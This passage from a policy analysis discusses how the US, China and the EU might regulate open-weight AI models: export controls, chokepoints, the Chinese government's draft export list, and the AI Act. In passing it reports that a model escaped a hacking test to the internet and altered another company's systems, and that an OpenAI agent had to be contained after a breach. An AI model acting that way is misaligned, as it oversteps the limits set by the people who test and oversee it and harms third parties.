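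MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he thinks it went too far in winning those models an exemption from safety review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a hacking test, it reached the internet because of a mistake in the outside tester's set-up and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting a model from testing on the grounds that its developer intends to publish it.

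### Washington's response to GLM-5.3

The US government tested GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published it, but does not appear to have restricted it. On 24 September, a week after CAISI's assessment, Trump was hosting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. That day, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that AI safety was on many policymakers' minds, but that what to do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention".

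*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had left open the option of sanctions, and also discusses legal liability for companies that host Chinese models. Sanctions could make publishing a dangerous model more expensive for a Chinese developer, and liability could discourage American companies from offering it, but neither would forbid the developer to publish it.

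The US government had acted much faster against a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because someone might have found a way around the models' hacking safeguards. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this as the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Within days Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run, regardless of borders.

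The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. The government still obtained the additional safeguards, because Anthropic could change its safeguards and wanted its customers back. Z.ai could not have made the same agreement for GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded it.

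### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article for Lawfare, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". The law can get hold of a model at several points before and after publication:

| Where a government acts | What it can do | What it cannot do |
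|---|---|---|
| A developer's unpublished weights | Require a licence before they go abroad | Stop a foreign developer from training an equivalent |
| A closed model's service | Have the developer cut off some or all users | Affect open models that do similar work |
| Download sites and cloud companies | Make them remove a model or refuse to run it | Delete private copies or reach hosts abroad |
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Slow the training of later models | Weaken a model that is already public |

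American rules have tended not to restrict publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but exempted any model whose developer had already published it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, cites this as one of three exemptions that made the rule largely symbolic. A company could need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

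An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that export controls on open models would be porous and would damage innovation and American influence. It preferred assessing each model's risk and choosing a form of release to suit it. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) supports the doubts about enforcement. It reports that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. A later Just Security article accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause costly delays, but says they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

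Download sites and cloud companies are the most promising places for governments to restrict a model after publication, because few people can run the largest models themselves. MacCarthy notes that most users would have to get such a model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach.

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American companies while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". He answers that governments ban guns although some criminals still get them, and that a ban would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because a smuggled file, unlike a smuggled gun, can be copied without limit.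 A ban would probably keep dangerous models from casual offenders. It would do much less to stop a criminal group with money and a foreign server, and such a group is more able to afford attacks like those Epoch AI built against Firefox.

An American ban might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system for weights to include free speech protections whether or not they do.

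### China's support for open release

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could do more than the US government to end their release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The same inference applies to GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published eleven days after his article came out.

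Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both open source and security, and has not decided how to balance them. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must encourage open source, and many people took this as an endorsement of open weights whatever the danger. Webster disagrees, pointing out that the phrase Xi used goes back to a 2017 national plan, before large language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable.

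Open release has served China well so far. It has put Chinese models into use around the world and won attention for start-ups that need investors and staff. It also suits companies short of chips, because users can run the models on hardware that the companies do not have to supply. Cheap open models also undercut American companies' prices, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls.

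Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online has to get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without an AI model, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is a more likely reason for a crackdown.

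The government's main proposal since then fits that guess. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. They proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. A commerce ministry spokesperson said such technology could be used against China's critical infrastructure, defence industry and core government systems, and could endanger humanity if it reached non-state groups (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

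The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how a company supplies it abroad:

| Form of supply | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on machines abroad | Controlled |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
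| Use through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson says the automatic licences would be issued more or less on application, and that the purpose is to support open-source innovation. Like the American rule of 2025, the draft makes it easier to release a model to everyone than to install it for one foreign customer. Chinese developers would still have to apply for a licence before publishing a model, and Beijing could later tighten the requirements.

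Licences apply only to restricted technologies, and the draft would ban some other exports outright. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists among the banned exports any large model trained on what China classes as core data, and high-performance agents built mainly for sensitive government or military work. Neither category describes GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban on technology for generating malicious code is harder to interpret. Open release can continue as before if the ban covers only specialised tools, but if it covers any general model that can write a working exploit, it would forbid publication of the strongest Chinese models, and the promised automatic licences would be of little use for them. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export, which favours the narrow reading.

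Companies must already register some technology exports, although China's revised list of prohibited and restricted exports is still a draft. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), the official notice, requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. The company has to name the recipient, the destination and the intended use, which is hard to do for a file that anyone may download. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after registration began, so the requirement did not stop that release.

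### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the most capable open models more strictly than other open models. It exempts free and open-source models from some duties, such as supplying technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. General-purpose models that pose systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption. The Act links systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

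The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, about as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Leading developers already train on that much text. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

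The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights, though one that withholds them can more easily correct problems after a serious incident.

The Act does not ban publishing models above a set level of danger, but under it the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, the same month Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A recall could keep European companies from offering a model, but it would not remove private copies, and fines do little to deter a developer that has no business in Europe.

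Europe also has few strong models of its own. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* describes a choice between closed American models and open Chinese ones, and warns that adopting the latter uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Banning the Chinese models would leave European companies more dependent on the American ones.

### Competition and defence

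The commercial argument has probably done most to protect open release in Washington. The industry letter that Microsoft hosted compared open weights to open-source software, on which generations of American engineers and entrepreneurs had built. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. If the US restricted its own open models, users elsewhere would probably turn to Chinese ones. Hedlin also worries about this, but concludes that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

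This is a good argument against an American ban on American open-weight models, but a much weaker one against testing, which need not prevent a release. It also depends on Chinese developers continuing to release open-weight models, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about Meta.

Supporters of open release also argue that it helps defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes the irony that a Chinese open model had helped to contain an OpenAI agent while the US government was considering a ban on such models. That case is evidence against banning every Chinese open model, but much weaker evidence against limiting stronger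 models.

Supporters of restrictions have to explain what a safety review would achieve if users can remove a model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also undermine closed models, by distilling or fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can detect such attempts and ban the users responsible. A better answer is that reviewers should test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and use the result to decide whether the developer should release it.

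A government's decision to end open release would hold only if other countries respected it. MacCarthy therefore wants the US and China to agree on narrow, technical limits, and notes that their police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. He would require any model sold in the US, open or closed, to pass American safety tests, to give Chinese developers a reason to accept the tests. He argues that Washington has given up that leverage by exempting open models from its own review.
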